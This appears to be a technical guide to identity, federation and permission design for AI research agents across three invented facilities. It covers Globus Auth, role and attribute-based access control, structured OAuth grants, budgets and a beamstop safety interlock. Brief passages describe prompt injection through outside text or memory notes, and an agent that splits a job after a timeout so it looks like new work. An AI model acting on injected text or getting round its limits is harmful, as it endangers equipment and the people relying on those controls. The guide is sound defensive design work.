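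This argument supports short-lived credentials better than it supports short-lived identities. A new identity does not clean the agent's memory, which the campaign agent needs to choose the next sample. If every job had a new identity, facility C would see 1,500 unrelated principals in a month and would struggle to add up their node-hours or suspend them together. Mark Novak, a commenter on the post, added that the service verifying all these identities would have to be fast and almost never fail. Even the post's own sample keeps a lasting element by placing each session's identity under the user's name. The campaign can get most of the benefit by keeping one actor record and issuing short-lived credentials that refer to it.

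### Which changes should force re-registration

*Governable Individuals* identifies a gap in ordinary delegation. Whoever grants the authority fixes its scope at the start, and new abilities the agent gains later never trigger a fresh decision. Otsuka and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, an identity that includes hashes of the model and software version, so that any change to the model invalidates it. The facility would notice a new model, but a minor model update on day 9 would also cut the agent off from its record of the first eight days.

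A middle course, called re-registration here, is to keep the agent's identifier but suspend its access after some changes. The responsible person then submits a new version of the record, and each facility decides whether to accept it. Re-registration makes sense when a change could affect what the agent decides or what it can reach.

| Change | Identifier | Access |
|---|---|---|
| New key, or a restart on the same machine | Same | Continues |
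| Software update that leaves the model, instructions and tools alone | Same | Continues once the university has approved the new image |
| Move to another machine the university controls | Same | Continues once SPIRE has checked the machine |
| Move to a machine outside the university | Same | Re-registration |
| Model that the record does not list | Same | Re-registration, after a test |
| Edited standing instructions | Same | Re-registration |
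| New tool | Same | Re-registration |
| Memory that grows through normal work | Same | Continues |
| Memory that someone edits, replaces or imports | Same | Re-registration |
| New responsible person | Same | Re-registration |
| Second copy of the agent running at the same time | New | Separate registration |
| New research goal | New | Separate registration |

Memory is the hardest case. Some agents save new skills as they work, and these can be programs or notes. A reasonable rule is to treat a saved skill as a new tool if it accesses equipment or a service that the record does not list. This rule won't catch hidden instructions in an ordinary note, so the facility's limits still have to hold when the agent's memory can't be trusted.

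If a gateway chooses between models, as on Studio, the record can list several approved ones, and the gateway must refuse all others. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a way to test a replacement. The tester swaps the model, keeps the agent's description, memory, rules and tasks the same, and looks at three kinds of evidence: the agent's account of itself, an independent model's judgement, and a comparison with known correct answers. A facility should give the most weight to the comparison with known answers. In the invented campaign, the scientist could test both models on 20 past decisions from facility A, including some about unsafe requests that the agent should reject.

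### The identity record for the invented agent

The university keeps the campaign agent's record. All the entries below are invented.

| Field | Entry at registration | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Agent-0417 | Never, and nobody reuses it |
| Kind | AI agent | Never |
| Purpose | 30-day search for a new material | A new purpose needs a new record |
| Responsible person | The scientist, with a named colleague as deputy | Re-registration |
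| Models | One exact version and one tested substitute | Re-registration for any other |
| Standing instructions | Hash of the file | Re-registration |
| Tools | Synthesis queue at A, scan control at B, job submission at C, with versions | Re-registration for any addition |
| Memory | Storage location and a hash of each night's copy | Every night |
| Host and software | University cloud account, hash of the container image, SPIFFE name | At each approved move or update |
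| Keys | Public half of the current key, with its expiry date | At each renewal |
| Local names | The agent's account name at A, B and C | When a facility adds or removes one |
| Sub-agents | Identifiers of the three sub-agents, each with its own record | When one starts or retires |
| Dates | Start on day 1, end on day 30 | Re-registration for an extension |
| Status | Active, suspended or retired, with a history of every change | At each change |

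The record lists the agent's tools but grants no permissions. Wang and colleagues insist on this separation because proving who an actor is should not by itself give it any authority. Some entries are easier to verify than others. SPIRE can confirm the container image, but the university has to rely on the provider to report which version of a hosted model answered a request. The record includes a deputy so that someone can answer if A's staff call while the scientist is asleep.

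Before day 1, the scientist fills in the record, the university checks it and starts the agent in the registered container, and each facility adds its local name for the agent. When A's staff suspend the agent on day 12 because of the furnace, they can now give C the agent's identifier. C can then hold every job under that identifier while the scientist's three other projects carry on.

On day 17 the provider withdraws the main model and the tested substitute takes over. The identifier stays the same and no facility has to decide anything, but the record includes the time of the switch so that anyone who later doubts a result can check which model chose the experiment. On day 20 the scientist adds a tool that searches published papers. The tool would let outside text, possibly including prompt injections, reach the agent, so the agent's access stops until A, B and C have accepted the new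 version of the record.

The agent retires on day 30. South recommends removing its identity from every system, because if only its credentials are cancelled, an attacker could revive the registration and the trust attached to it. Wang and colleagues want to keep the retired identifier so that the history still makes sense. The campaign can do both. The facilities delete the agent's local accounts and permissions, C cancels any jobs still in the queue, and the university destroys the keys and transfers the files to the scientist. The record stays, marked as retired, so that anyone who finds Agent-0417 in an old log can look up what it was and who was responsible for it.

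## Get the identity accepted at every facility

Agent-0417 has a record at the university, but the staff at A, B and C have no reason yet to trust it. Each facility could investigate one agent itself, but not thousands. Research organisations use federation to avoid repeating such checks for every person, and agents can use much of the same infrastructure.

### How one institution's login works at another

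For a person, federation usually takes four steps:

1. The scientist picks her university from a list and logs in on the university's own page. The university is her identity provider, the organisation that vouches for her.
2. The university sends a signed statement to a broker, a service that universities and facilities both trust. The statement usually contains an identifier, her name and her email address.
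3. The broker checks the signature, converts the statement into a format the facility's software can read and passes it on.
4. The facility finds the local account that matches the identifier and applies its own rules to that account.

The fourth step, account mapping, links a user's home identity to an account she already has at the facility. NERSC's *Federated Identity* describes how she does this by logging in to both once. After that, either login gives her the same files and computing time. She still has to apply to NERSC for the account, and for now she must also keep its password and one-time code up to date.

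NERSC also requires the home institution to belong to InCommon, a US federation of universities and research organisations. The institution must release the identifier, name and email address that NERSC needs, and take part in Sirtfi, a framework for responding to security incidents together. So far NERSC accepts only logins from Department of Energy institutions, with others to follow in a later phase, so the invented scientist couldn't use her university login there yet, even if her university met every condition. Federated login doesn't work over SSH, but a user can log in through a browser and download an SSH key.

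The first step is the problem for an agent, because university login services identify staff and students and are designed for a person at a browser. The scientist can complete the four steps herself, but the agent needs another way to prove its own identity to the facility.

### CILogon and Globus Auth

Many universities' login services use SAML, an older standard for exchanging login statements. Newer services tend to use OpenID Connect, which adds identity information to OAuth. CILogon translates between the two. ACCESS, a programme that gives US researchers time on shared computers, relies on CILogon, as does Globus Auth, Globus's login and permission service. Globus supports more than 2,000 identity providers, and over 50 research facilities have connected to it directly instead of joining InCommon.

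Globus Auth also issues tokens, so it can be the authorisation server for a facility that doesn't run its own. It fills a gap in OAuth by letting a facility's service check with Globus that a token it receives is valid and intended for that service. According to the Globus specification, the service can also look up the token's scope, who consented and which program is making the request.

For agents, the program's identity is the useful part. If the university registers Agent-0417 as a separate client, facility C can learn from one token that the scientist gave permission and that this agent is using it. South wants agent tokens to provide much the same information. But if a software company registers its agent once for all its customers, C can learn from the client identity only which product is calling.

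A program can also log in to Globus as itself, using its own ID and secret, with nobody present. The Department of Energy's *Globus Tools* (2026) recommends either this method or refresh tokens for automation. The program's own login is appealing for a month-long campaign, but the token identifies only the agent, so C's staff would need the university's record to find the person responsible.

*ISS26* (Globus, 2026), an announcement for an April conference talk, said that Globus had expanded Auth to support "non-human agents" but did not explain how. The features in the Globus user guide, such as application identities and refresh tokens for tasks that last weeks, work equally well for ordinary scripts. A designer can rely on Globus to recognise registered software, but should get any assurance about the model behind that software from the university.

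Facilities also need to know about three details of Globus Auth:

- Developers can register a program without anyone's approval. A client identity therefore shows that requests come from the registered program, but not that the university ever checked it.
- A user can link up to 20 identities, and logging in with one can open everything that the others can reach. If the scientist links a personal Google account, a thief who breaks into it may get her access at C. C can guard against this with a policy that restricts which institutions' logins count or demands a second factor.
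- Some universities give old usernames to new people. Globus assigns each identity a number that it never reuses, and facilities should put that number in their access lists.

### A gateway built on Globus Auth

FIRST is a gateway through which researchers use AI models running on Argonne's computers. It combines the broker's identity check with the facility's own rules (Tanikanti, Côté and colleagues, *FIRST*, 2025). The user logs in through her institution and gets a Globus token, which her software sends with each request. The gateway checks the token and applies a policy on who may use the platform. It then checks which Globus groups she belongs to, so that a sensitive project can limit its models to its own members.

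If she passes, the gateway forwards the request to the computing cluster under a single identity that belongs to the administrators. Users never see the secret for that identity, so they can't bypass the gateway. The cluster runs only functions that the administrators have registered.

This is a shared service account, which is tolerable here because it can do very little and the gateway keeps its own log of each user's activity. Without that log, nobody could tell from the cluster's records who had asked for what.

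In its first ten months the service handled 8.7 million requests from 76 users. That is good evidence that the arrangement can withstand heavy automated use, but little evidence that it works across institutions, because ALCF runs both the original machine and Polaris, the second one the team connected. According to ALCF's *Inference Endpoints*, a person must also log in again every seven days, which would mean five logins over the invented campaign.

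### Tokens that carry permissions

The problem is harder for particle physicists because their jobs run at many sites. The experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider spread their data and computing over the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), a network of computing centres in dozens of countries. Keeping an account for every physicist at every centre would take a lot of work. SciTokens, a format US researchers developed, and the closely related WLCG tokens avoid this by putting the permission in the token itself. One token might let its holder read the files in a certain directory until four o'clock, and another might allow submitting jobs.

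The physicist's collaboration, not her university, issues and signs the token. A storage site that trusts the collaboration checks the signature against the collaboration's published key, reads the permission in the token and delivers the file. The site doesn't have to give the physicist a personal account or contact a broker for each request.

These tokens suit agents because the issuer can limit each one to the permissions a task needs. WLCG tokens can also list the holder's groups and leave each site to decide what those groups may do. As with other tokens, a thief can use one until it expires, and a site that checks only permissions may overlook who the holder is. A beamline should require the issuer to put the agent's own identifier in the token's field for the holder's identity.

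The AARC blueprint, a design from EU-funded projects on access for research collaborations, places a proxy between universities' login services and a collaboration's services. Each service needs to trust only the proxy, which can add facts such as group membership to the information the university provides about a user. *AI4EOSC* (2025) describes a platform for AI research that follows this design. Its single login service accepts identities from two larger federation services, and a user's groups determine whether they get a short demonstration or the full resources. This design leaves less room for error in each service, but a fault in the shared login service affects all of them.

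### The American Science Cloud

The most ambitious attempt to connect facilities is the American Science Cloud (AmSC), which the Department of Energy launched in October 2025. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a national initiative to speed up science with AI. In Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026), deputy project lead Inder Monga says that the 17 national laboratories and 28 user facilities require dozens of different login systems. AmSC is meant to give them a common identity layer.

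In January, the American Science Cloud (2026) reported that users could log in to its first portals with ESnet or OLCF accounts. By April, researchers at a hackathon were running agents on supercomputers. *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections* (Corley, 2026) describes one of these agents, built on Claude Code, which received a one-line request to train a small image-recognition model. It wrote the scripts, authenticated to ALCF's programming interface and to Globus, moved the files, ran the job on Polaris and returned the result in under two minutes. Corley doesn't specify whose identity the agent used.

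Access lagged behind the agents. In May, Corley's list of gaps to close before October included "Per-facility accounts still required" and the manual approval of each Globus ID. *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026) described the login that month as Globus plus an approved list, open only to the department's laboratories.

At a summit in July, the department demonstrated single sign-on (one login for many services). FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reports that the system would let any partner institution in through a federated identity, and that project director Gina Tourassi described it as an administrative challenge as well as a technical one.

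The sign-up instructions are more restrictive. American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* limits access to approved teams from the first phase of Genesis awards. Staff of several national laboratories can use an existing login. The list of institutions includes no universities, and anyone whose institution isn't on it has to apply for a separate AmSC account with a new password. The scientist in the invented campaign would therefore currently keep the three existing accounts and need another one.

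The plan includes agents. In *Building the American Science Cloud*, Bard and Huck describe an architecture in which human, agent and workload identities stay attributable across organisations, credentials are limited to a project, and others can audit delegation. An illustration on the Department of Energy's *Getting Started for Genesis Mission Performers* also places the federated layer between "users/user agents" and the laboratories' resources.

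But the account instructions cover only people, who join a project as its leader, co-leader or member, and include no procedure for registering an agent. *Model Access Gateway (MAG)*, American Science Cloud's guide to its AI model service, lists agentic workflows as "planned but not yet active". Berkeley Lab's account of the identity layer doesn't mention agent identities at all. A designer should ask about agent identity on AmSC, but plan the campaign without it.

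The delay is more institutional than technical. In a presentation on an earlier federation pilot at the department's laboratories, Shankar (2020) listed two open policy questions: what each facility needs to know about a user, and how to map federated identities to local accounts. Facilities were still working on the second six years later.

### What a valid login leaves unsettled

Even if C receives a valid token that identifies both the scientist and the agent, it doesn't know how carefully anyone checked those identities. The strength of those checks is called identity assurance, and ACCESS includes a field for it in the statements it sends to other services. Globus also accepts Google, ORCID and GitHub logins for people without an institutional one, and a facility may reasonably want more assurance than those provide. The systems above offer no comparable rating for agents. The university's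 record can fill this gap only if C knows what the university does before approving an entry.

NERSC skips its own one-time code if the home institution signals that the user has already given a second factor, and otherwise asks for the code. In a long campaign, even a correct signal is weak evidence of who controls the agent, because it describes the scientist's login on day 1 and somebody else could have taken control by day 19.

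The facility is almost entirely responsible for applying export and nationality rules. The statement that ACCESS sends contains identifiers, names and the assurance field, but not citizenship, so a centre with OLCF's restrictions has to ask for it separately. For an agent, the facility should check everyone who can give it instructions, including the deputy in the university's record, and ask where the agent's model runs. If the agent sends controlled data from C to a model hosted elsewhere, the data has left C regardless of the scientist's citizenship.

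A contract has to settle who is liable for damage. An institution that takes part in Sirtfi agrees to help with security incidents, but that doesn't determine who pays for a ruined detector. Facilities such as the Advanced Photon Source already have legal agreements with their users' institutions, so the easiest solution is probably to name the agent in the existing agreement by its identifier.

A facility can recognise an agent and still refuse it access. The Department of Energy tells Genesis teams that access to a model or an agent does not by itself authorise them to use any data or tools. On AmSC, recognised users get only the resources allocated to their account, according to American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A*. Facilities do give up some freedom by joining, because American Science Cloud's *Federated ID / SSO* requires partners that contribute services or equipment to adopt the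 common sign-on.

Foster (2026), in *Data Challenges Facing the Genesis Mission*, argues that Globus Auth already lets laboratories enforce their own policies without a central owner. He is a founder of Globus and is promoting its product, but the rules at NERSC and in FIRST support him on this point. The scientist should therefore get each facility's written approval for the agent before day 1, because no login system will provide it.

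### When the broker fails

A facility can also do without a broker and make its own arrangement with each home institution, an approach called bilateral trust. The Genesis awards that FedScoop reported in July cover 342 institutions. Connecting each of them separately to 28 user facilities would take 9,576 arrangements, while connecting every institution and facility to a single broker would take 370.

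*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a form of bilateral trust designed for agents. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, a service that signs digital identity documents, and accepts documents signed by its partners' authorities, with no central authority above them. The system also verifies that an agent's model, tools and system prompt (its standing instructions) are the expected ones, which would catch some changes that a check of the container misses. The experiments covered 14 attack scenarios and six harmless tasks with five models, but they involved only two organisations, so they did not test whether the number of bilateral arrangements becomes a problem as more organisations join.

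Bilateral trust looks better when something breaks:

| Event | Central broker | Bilateral trust |
|---|---|---|
| The connecting service goes down | New logins stop at every facility that depends on it | One pair of organisations loses contact |
| An attacker takes control of it | The attacker may be able to pose as any user at any connected facility | The attacker can pose as one institution's users, where facilities trust that institution |
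| The university's login service goes down | Its users can't start new logins anywhere | The same |
| The university reports a stolen credential | One cancellation can reach every facility | The university has to notify each facility |

Either approach is workable for a campaign with three facilities. A university with hundreds of agents will probably need a broker, and facilities will then need a way to keep working when the broker is down. FIRST stores the results of token checks to speed up repeated requests, and a facility could do the same to get through a short outage. Signed tokens of the kind physicists use can keep working until they expire. With both methods, a cancelled token may also keep working for a while.

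C could reasonably trust a recent check for ten minutes, then hold new jobs and let running ones finish. B should be stricter and bring the instrument to a safe stop. At all three sites, staff must be able to stop the agent from their own controls when the broker is unreachable.

### The first request at A, B and C

In the invented campaign, the robotic laboratory at A is too small to join a federation, so it trusts the university directly. Before day 1 the two sign an agreement that covers damage, and the university sends A the public key of the sub-agent that will work there. A's manager confirms the key by phoning a number she already has. On the first morning the sub-agent signs a request for one synthesis. A's software checks the signature and finds the sub-agent's local account, which can use only the campaign's recipes. The robot starts work, and the scientist no longer has to log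 in there 60 times. However, the university has to tell A separately whenever it replaces the key.

The beamline at B uses Globus Auth. When the first samples arrive on day 3, the scientist logs in through her university and consents to the sub-agent's access. The university's system doesn't indicate that she used a second factor, so B requires her to approve the login on her phone. The sub-agent then presents a valid token and requests permission to move the sample stage. B identifies the scientist and the sub-agent and finds the right local account, but refuses the request because the floor coordinator hasn't posted the safety documents yet. The coordinator posts them an hour later, and the same request succeeds.

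C also uses Globus Auth, and it receives the university's signal. The sub-agent submits a one-node test job with its token. C's job service checks the token with Globus and receives the identities of the scientist and the sub-agent. It maps them to a local account that C created for this campaign, which has no access to her three other projects. C then applies its own rules. The scientist is an approved user on the project, her nationality check is complete, and the sub-agent is on the list that C's staff accepted before day 1. The job enters the queue, and C logs both identities with it.

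## Write the agent's roles and limits

C accepted the sub-agent's one-node test job because the scientist, her project and the sub-agent were all on its lists. Those lists don't help C decide whether to accept a later request for 500 nodes, or for a program nobody at C has seen before. The scientist and the three facilities still have to write down what the agent may do at each site, and how much, in a form that software can check at every request.

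### Users, roles, permissions and sessions

For people, a common way to do this is role-based access control (RBAC). A role is a named set of permissions, such as "beamline operator", that an administrator can assign to many principals. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, defined the basic model like this:

- U, R, P and S are the sets of users, roles, permissions and sessions. A session is one period of use by one user.
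- UA ⊆ U × R is the user assignment, a set of pairs that each give one user one role.
- PA ⊆ P × R is the permission assignment, a set of pairs that each put one permission into one role.
- Each session s belongs to a single user for as long as it lasts. The roles active in it can change, but UA must give all of them to that user.

During a session, the user has every permission that PA assigns to any active role. The users in the paper are people, but Sandhu and colleagues already noted that the idea of a user extends to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots".

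Suppose C has a role called Simulation User, with permission to submit a job, check its status and cancel it. C adds the pair (sub-agent, Simulation User) to UA, which lets the sub-agent do all three. On day 30, C deletes that pair. If C changes the role's permissions, the change applies to everyone who holds the role.

Assigning permissions to roles works well where people come and go but the work stays much the same, as at a supercomputer centre that hosts a new batch of agents every month. Sandhu and colleagues cite a study of 28 organisations, which found that the permissions in a role changed more slowly than its members.

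Basic role-based access control lets users choose which of their roles are active. A user can keep a powerful role inactive until a task needs it, which limits the damage from mistakes. Leaving that choice to an agent is risky because a prompt injection could cause it to activate every role it holds, so the facility should control activation instead.

### How four distinctions become 120 roles

The number of roles multiplies when a permission depends on several things. Suppose A, B and C agree on one list of roles for the scientist's four projects. They distinguish five types of task (reading results, starting work, cancelling it, moving data and calibrating equipment) and two classes of data (open and controlled). If every combination of facility, project, task and data class has its own role, the list has 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 120 entries. Some combinations may not occur, for instance if A holds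 no controlled data, so 120 is the maximum. A fifth project would add up to 30 more, and separate permissions for day and night would double the total.

Fourteen simple roles, one for each facility, project, task type and data class, would give the agent too much access, because the permissions of active roles add up. A role for facility C would have to contain everything the scientist's projects may do at C, and a role for the campaign would contain everything the campaign may do anywhere. An agent holding both roles would get all of these permissions, when it should get only the ones the roles share.

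Security specialists call this role explosion. The usual remedy is attribute-based access control (ABAC), which Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, define for US federal agencies. The system grants or denies each request by applying written rules to attributes of the requester, attributes of the object and conditions in the environment, such as the time or the temperature. An attribute is a named value, for example "project = campaign". One rule at C might be:

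*An agent on C's approved list may submit a job if the agent and the job belong to the same project, the data are open and the project has not ended.*

That rule covers all four projects, because it compares the agent's project with the job's and names neither.

Kuhn, Coyne and Weil (2010) point out in *Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* that n yes-or-no attributes have 2ⁿ combinations, so in the worst case a system needs 2ⁿ roles or 2ⁿ rules. Rules are quick to write, whereas roles can take many months to design, but roles are easier to review. With roles, a reviewer can easily look up who may do what. With rules, a reviewer may have to run a large set of them in exactly the order the system does to find out what one user can do.

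Kuhn and colleagues suggest using roles for the attributes that rarely change and rules for the rest. With ten attributes, four of them stable, this takes at most 16 roles and 64 rules, whereas using only roles or only rules could take up to 1,024. In their role-centric version, rules can only remove permissions, so the user gets only the permissions that the active roles contain and the rules allow.

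This is probably the best choice for a research facility, because a safety reviewer can learn the most that the agent could do by reading only the role. The scientist's projects would need 15 roles, one for each facility and task type, with rules to check the project and the data class.

A shared list of roles is hard to achieve across institutions. Hu and colleagues give the example of one organisation whose "Job Lead" is another's "Task Lead", so someone has to maintain a translation. "Operator" could mean permission to queue a recipe at facility A and to move every motor at facility B. The three facilities in the campaign therefore keep their own role names and agree on the actual permissions. Hu and colleagues also warn that a system can make access decisions from attributes alone and lose track of who made the request, so each facility still has to log the agent's identifier.

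### Putting the details into an OAuth grant

An OAuth scope string such as "submit-jobs" has no standard way to state a size or an amount. Otsuka and colleagues add that OAuth has no mapping between scopes and what an agent is capable of. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), an extension by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, replaces the string with a structured object. Their own example is permission to transfer 45 euros to one particular merchant. For C it might look like this:

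```
{
  "type": "campaign_job",
  "actions": ["submit", "status", "cancel"],
  "identifier": "campaign-project",
  "programs": ["relax", "adsorb", "diffract"],
  "max_nodes": 64,
  "max_node_hours_per_job": 100
}
```

The standard defines the first three fields, and C invented the others. The authorisation server must reject an unknown type, or a field that the type doesn't allow. So if the agent's software misspells "max_nodes", the request fails instead of going through without a limit. The scientist also sees these details when she consents, which are much more informative than "submit-jobs".

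A reviewer has to read such objects carefully, because an object that uses the standard's common fields requests every combination of the values in them. If a sub-agent at B asks in one object for "read" and "write" on "raw measurements" and "notes", it gets all four combinations, including permission to overwrite the raw measurements. To read the measurements and write only the notes, it has to send two objects.

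Comparing two grants is also difficult. When a program asks for a new token with narrower permissions, the server has to determine whether they are narrower, and Lodderstedt and colleagues state that no standard method exists. For example, lowering the maximum temperature narrows a grant, but lowering the minimum distance between sample and detector widens it. The server can get this right only if somebody has programmed it with the meaning of each field.

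Each facility defines its own types, and the standard provides no way for software to look them up. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way to do so, along with error messages that identify missing details. It is still a draft, so for now the university's developers would have to get the definitions from all three facilities by hand.

### Budgets, time windows, ranges and dangerous pairs

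A role can include permission to submit jobs, but it doesn't track how many have been submitted, so the permission is the same after 1,500 jobs as before the first. A structured grant has the same weakness. C could write "20,000 node-hours" into each of the campaign's 720 hourly tokens, and the last one would still show the full 20,000, regardless of earlier use. Something has to keep a running total, and the service that does the work is the natural choice.

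The total must also stay correct when requests arrive together. Suppose 60 node-hours are left and two jobs of 40 each arrive at once. If C compares each with the 60 before deducting either, it accepts both. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recommends checking the balance and reserving the amount in one indivisible step. After C reserves 40 node-hours for the first job, only 20 remain, so it refuses the second.

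Retries are harder to recognise from agents than from scripts. A script repeats the same request under the same identifier, so the service can recognise the duplicate. An agent may respond to a timeout with a new plan, such as splitting an 80-node-hour job into two 40-node-hour jobs that look like new work. C can't always detect this, but it can keep the first job's 80 node-hours reserved until it knows whether that job ran. The same rule at A would count a synthesis as used until the robot's log shows that it never started.

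A limit on total node-hours doesn't control how fast an agent uses them, so an agent with 20,000 node-hours could use them all in a weekend. A daily cap prevents this. If the agent's authority also has a time window, C should check the end date when it accepts a job and again when the job starts, because a job accepted on day 30 might not start until day 32.

Limiting an agent to set parameter ranges works only if software can interpret each parameter. GlueX, a nuclear physics experiment at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, has a service that runs simulations on request. Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* that the service's event generators took free-form inputs and that users set up the software environment by typing shell commands into a comment field. Numerical limits on the other fields would do little to restrict an agent that could write in that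 comment field.

Some actions are safe separately but not together. Suppose B has a beamstop (a small block that keeps the direct X-ray beam off the detector) and attenuators (filters that weaken the beam). To measure how much of the beam passes through a sample, the operator moves the beamstop out and leaves the attenuators in. To record scattering, the operator puts the beamstop back and takes the attenuators out. If both are out, the full beam hits the detector and can ruin it.

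RBAC's dynamic separation of duty looks right for this. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) defines it as a pair (role set, n), where no user may have n or more roles from the set active at once. B could create the roles Transmission and Scattering and set n to 2. The paper's static version wouldn't work here because it forbids assigning both roles to one user, and the sub-agent needs both.

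The dynamic rule fails too, because the equipment stays where the agent left it. The sub-agent could move the beamstop out as Transmission, drop that role, take up Scattering and remove the attenuators, without having both roles active at once. Two sub-agents with one role each could do the same. Sandhu and colleagues warned that separation of duty fails when one person has two user identifiers, and they put control over sequences of operations outside RBAC. B needs a rule that checks the beamstop's position before anything removes the attenuators. The rule should be in the instrument's control software so that it applies no matter who sends the command.

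### What researchers have built by late 2026

Zhou and Zhang sort recent work on agents into four families:

- Policy specification produces the rules. With AgentSpec, developers write checks that run when a given event occurs. MiniScope selects the permissions that a proposed plan needs.
- Identity and delegation tie authority to a particular agent. AIP uses signed credentials to bind it to specific calls, and Bounded Agents keeps a history and a budget for each session.
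- Action and resource enforcement checks each operation as it happens. Progent tests the arguments of a tool call against conditions, while ceLLMate intercepts a browser agent's requests to websites.
- Information-flow control restricts where data may go after the agent has read them. CaMeL tracks which values came from which source and checks them before each tool call.

A campaign needs at least one limit from every family. A limit on node-hours, for example, does not stop an agent from copying a confidential file into a message if the agent is allowed to read the file and send messages.

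The survey's most useful warning is that a limit can be lost between the families. Suppose a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. If the system then issues a credential that covers sending mail in general, the mail service will accept it as genuine and let the agent write to Bob. Zhou and Zhang require that the credentials and checks permit only effects that the policy allows. A designer can test this by naming, for each limit, the software that would refuse a request beyond it. If nobody can name any, the limit is written down but not enforced.

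They also argue that least privilege should begin with the choice of plan. If A(π) is the authority that plan π requires and G is the authority already granted, the agent should look for a good enough plan with A(π) ⊆ G before it asks for more. The campaign agent could analyse B's images with a program at C or send them to a commercial service. A designer who derived permissions from the second plan would allow a data export that the task doesn't require, so it is better to write the limits before the agent starts planning.

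Several problems remain unsolved. Developers lack good descriptions of a tool's hidden effects, such as when a service starts forwarding data elsewhere without changing its interface. Approvals can lose their conditions when an agent summarises them. Services differ in whether they can cancel a request or report its outcome, which makes recovery hard to plan. Benchmarks rarely detect overly broad permissions that go unused.

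The survey compares how systems work and the assumptions they rely on, but it doesn't rank them by measured performance. Its worked examples are reports, emails and purchases. Burning out a detector can't be reversed the way a wrong purchase often can, so a facility should expect to write its own rules for equipment.

### Broad reading and narrow writing at GlueX

Panta and colleagues come closer to a facility's needs. They mostly assess whether GlueX's data are ready for AI, but they also set out what an agent should be able to do there. They recommend letting agents search widely while limiting their authority to act. An agent could search the run records, calibrations, documents and data catalogues that the person it represents may see, as long as searching changes nothing and the number of queries is limited.

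Write access would require a short-lived credential that names both the person and the agent and limits their authority by tool, action, target, time and approval status. The language model may choose an operation and fill in its parameters, but deterministic code checks the request. The agent would never receive a database password, general shell access or an unrestricted token. It could start only registered workflows, each with a scientific owner, a fixed version and bounded parameters. Panta and colleagues add that being widely copied doesn't give a script scientific authority.

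An agent could also draft a correction to a run record or propose a new calibration. It should not approve a calibration, publish a record, delete a required copy of data, change who has access or alter a service's policy. These actions would normally be left out of an autonomous agent's tools and reserved for a person.

This advice is sensible, but it is still mostly a design. The interface that would let agents query GlueX's databases under their own limited identities has only been proposed, and the paper covers a single facility. Broad read access is also easier to accept within one collaboration than across a scientist's three unrelated projects, because anything an agent reads can end up in what it writes. Panta and colleagues allow for this by letting agents find descriptions of restricted data without opening the data. Similarly, agents in the invented campaign can search every catalogue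 but open only the campaign's own files.

### The campaign's permission table

All the entries below are invented. Each sub-agent gets the row for its own facility and the last row.

| Facility | The sub-agent may | Total and timing | Limits on each request | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, robotic laboratory | Queue, check and cancel syntheses | 400 syntheses, at most 20 a day | 8 registered recipes; furnace between 200 and 900 °C; up to 2 g per sample | Adding recipes; calibrating the furnace; discarding samples |
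| B, X-ray beamline | Move the sample stage, beamstop and attenuators; take exposures | 48 hours, in 8-hour shifts on days 3, 8, 13, 19, 24 and 29 | Exposures up to 5 minutes; never beamstop and attenuators out together | Moving the detector; approving a calibration |
| C, supercomputer centre | Submit, check and cancel jobs | 1,500 jobs and 20,000 node-hours, at most 75 jobs and 1,000 node-hours a day | 3 registered programs; up to 64 nodes and 100 node-hours per job | Installing programs; raising the budget |
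| All three | Search catalogues; read the campaign's data; add new results | Days 1 to 30, at most 100 searches an hour | Open data only; results go only to the other two facilities and the university | Publishing; deleting raw data; changing anyone's access, including this table |

The daily caps are about one and a half times the average rate, so the agent can catch up after a delay. They also limit an agent that goes wrong to at most a twentieth of A's or C's total in a day. An action within the caps can still be unsafe, so the table also limits individual requests.

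C puts the role, the project and the limits for each job into a structured grant, but keeps the running totals in its job service. A has no OAuth server, so its queue software holds the whole row. At B, the control software enforces the beamstop and attenuator rule.

At three in the morning on day 19, the sub-agent at C asks for 40 nodes for two hours, which is 80 node-hours. C checks the request in this order:

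1. The sub-agent's role includes submitting jobs.
2. The job belongs to the campaign, uses open data and runs a registered program.
3. Forty nodes is below the limit of 64, and 80 node-hours is below the limit of 100.
4. The campaign has used 11,200 node-hours, somewhat less than planned because C held its jobs after the furnace fault at A. Other jobs have reserved 300. The new request would bring the total to 11,580 of 20,000.
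5. Since midnight the campaign has used or reserved 60 node-hours and three jobs, so both daily caps leave plenty of room.

C reserves 80 node-hours and queues the job. The job finishes in an hour and a quarter and uses 50 node-hours, so C returns the other 30 to the budget.

At eleven the same morning, two hours into its fourth shift at B, the other sub-agent requests a ten-second exposure with the attenuators out. Its role includes exposures, the shift is booked, ten seconds is well within the limit, and it has used only 26 of its 48 hours. But it moved the beamstop out a few minutes earlier to measure transmission and hasn't put it back. B's control software refuses the request before any attenuator moves, and returns the name of the rule and the position of the beamstop. The sub-agent has permission to put the beamstop back, and the same request succeeds once it does.

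## Pass authority to sub-agents without widening it

When the sub-agent at B asked for an exposure with the beamstop out, it was following an instruction from the campaign agent, which was working for the scientist. All three have different permissions. If B checks only the sub-agent's permissions, anyone who can message the sub-agent can use those permissions.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

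In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers let it write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

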